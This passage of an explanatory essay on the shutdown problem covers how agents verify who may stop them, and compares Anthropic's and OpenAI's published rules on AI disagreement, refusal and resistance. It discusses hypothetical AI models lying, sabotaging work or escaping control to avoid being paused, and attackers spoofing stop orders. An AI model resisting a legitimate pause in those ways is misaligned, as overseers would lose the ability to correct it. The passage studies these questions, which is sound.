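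*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also drops the common rule that an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown. This is useful in the warehouse example, where the robot needs to persuade the operator to stop it.

The person giving the order may also be a toddler or an attacker, so the agent has to check whether the person has the authority to stop it, as a car has to check whether someone waving at it is a police officer. The agent can do this without judging whether the order is wise or relying on its model of what people want. An attacker who gets past the check could still stop a whole fleet at once. That could do real harm, since stalled cars in San Francisco have already delayed an ambulance.

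Finally, a binding order helps only if someone gives it in time. It offers no protection against a fault that nobody notices.

### Disagreement and resistance

An agent can stop when told to and still object. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's published rules for its general-purpose models, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Claude may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels and may refuse, like a conscientious objector, to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. But it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape human control. If someone with the proper authority tries to stop an action or pause the model, Claude may say that this is a mistake but should not use those means to prevent it. That authority lapses if, for example, someone has stolen the model.

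Askell and Carlsmith argue for this rule by comparing four cases. If a model has good values and accepts human control, little is lost, because its developers will rarely cause a catastrophe by stopping it. If its values are bad, human control lets people avert disasters. Without human control, a model with good values may still avoid catastrophe, but given current alignment methods this would be luck. A model with bad values and no human control could be catastrophic. The argument depends on mistaken stop orders rarely being disastrous, which is more plausible for a programming assistant than for software controlling an aircraft.

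In its rules for Claude, Anthropic acknowledges that it may impose restrictions it would regret if it could verify that a model was trustworthy. It also rejects complete obedience, because the model's good behaviour would then depend entirely on the people in charge of it. The company plans to give its models more autonomy as trust grows. In the meantime, it wants them to accept human control whether or not they find the argument for it convincing. This fits Carey's concern about faulty models, but the rules describe what Anthropic intends, and the company says that Claude's behaviour may not always match them.

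A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that if a model has complicated goals, developers can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear warning sign. This is a fair criticism of allowing refusals, since a refusal could come from good or bad values. It applies less to resistance such as lying or sabotage. The rules never permit a model to do either to avoid a legitimate pause, so both would still be clear warning signs.

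OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts more weight on following instructions. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the company's rules and instructions from developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. The document describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one for the models to pursue autonomously. This may make a refusal easier to interpret, but it also makes good results depend more on whoever writes the rules and gives the instructions.
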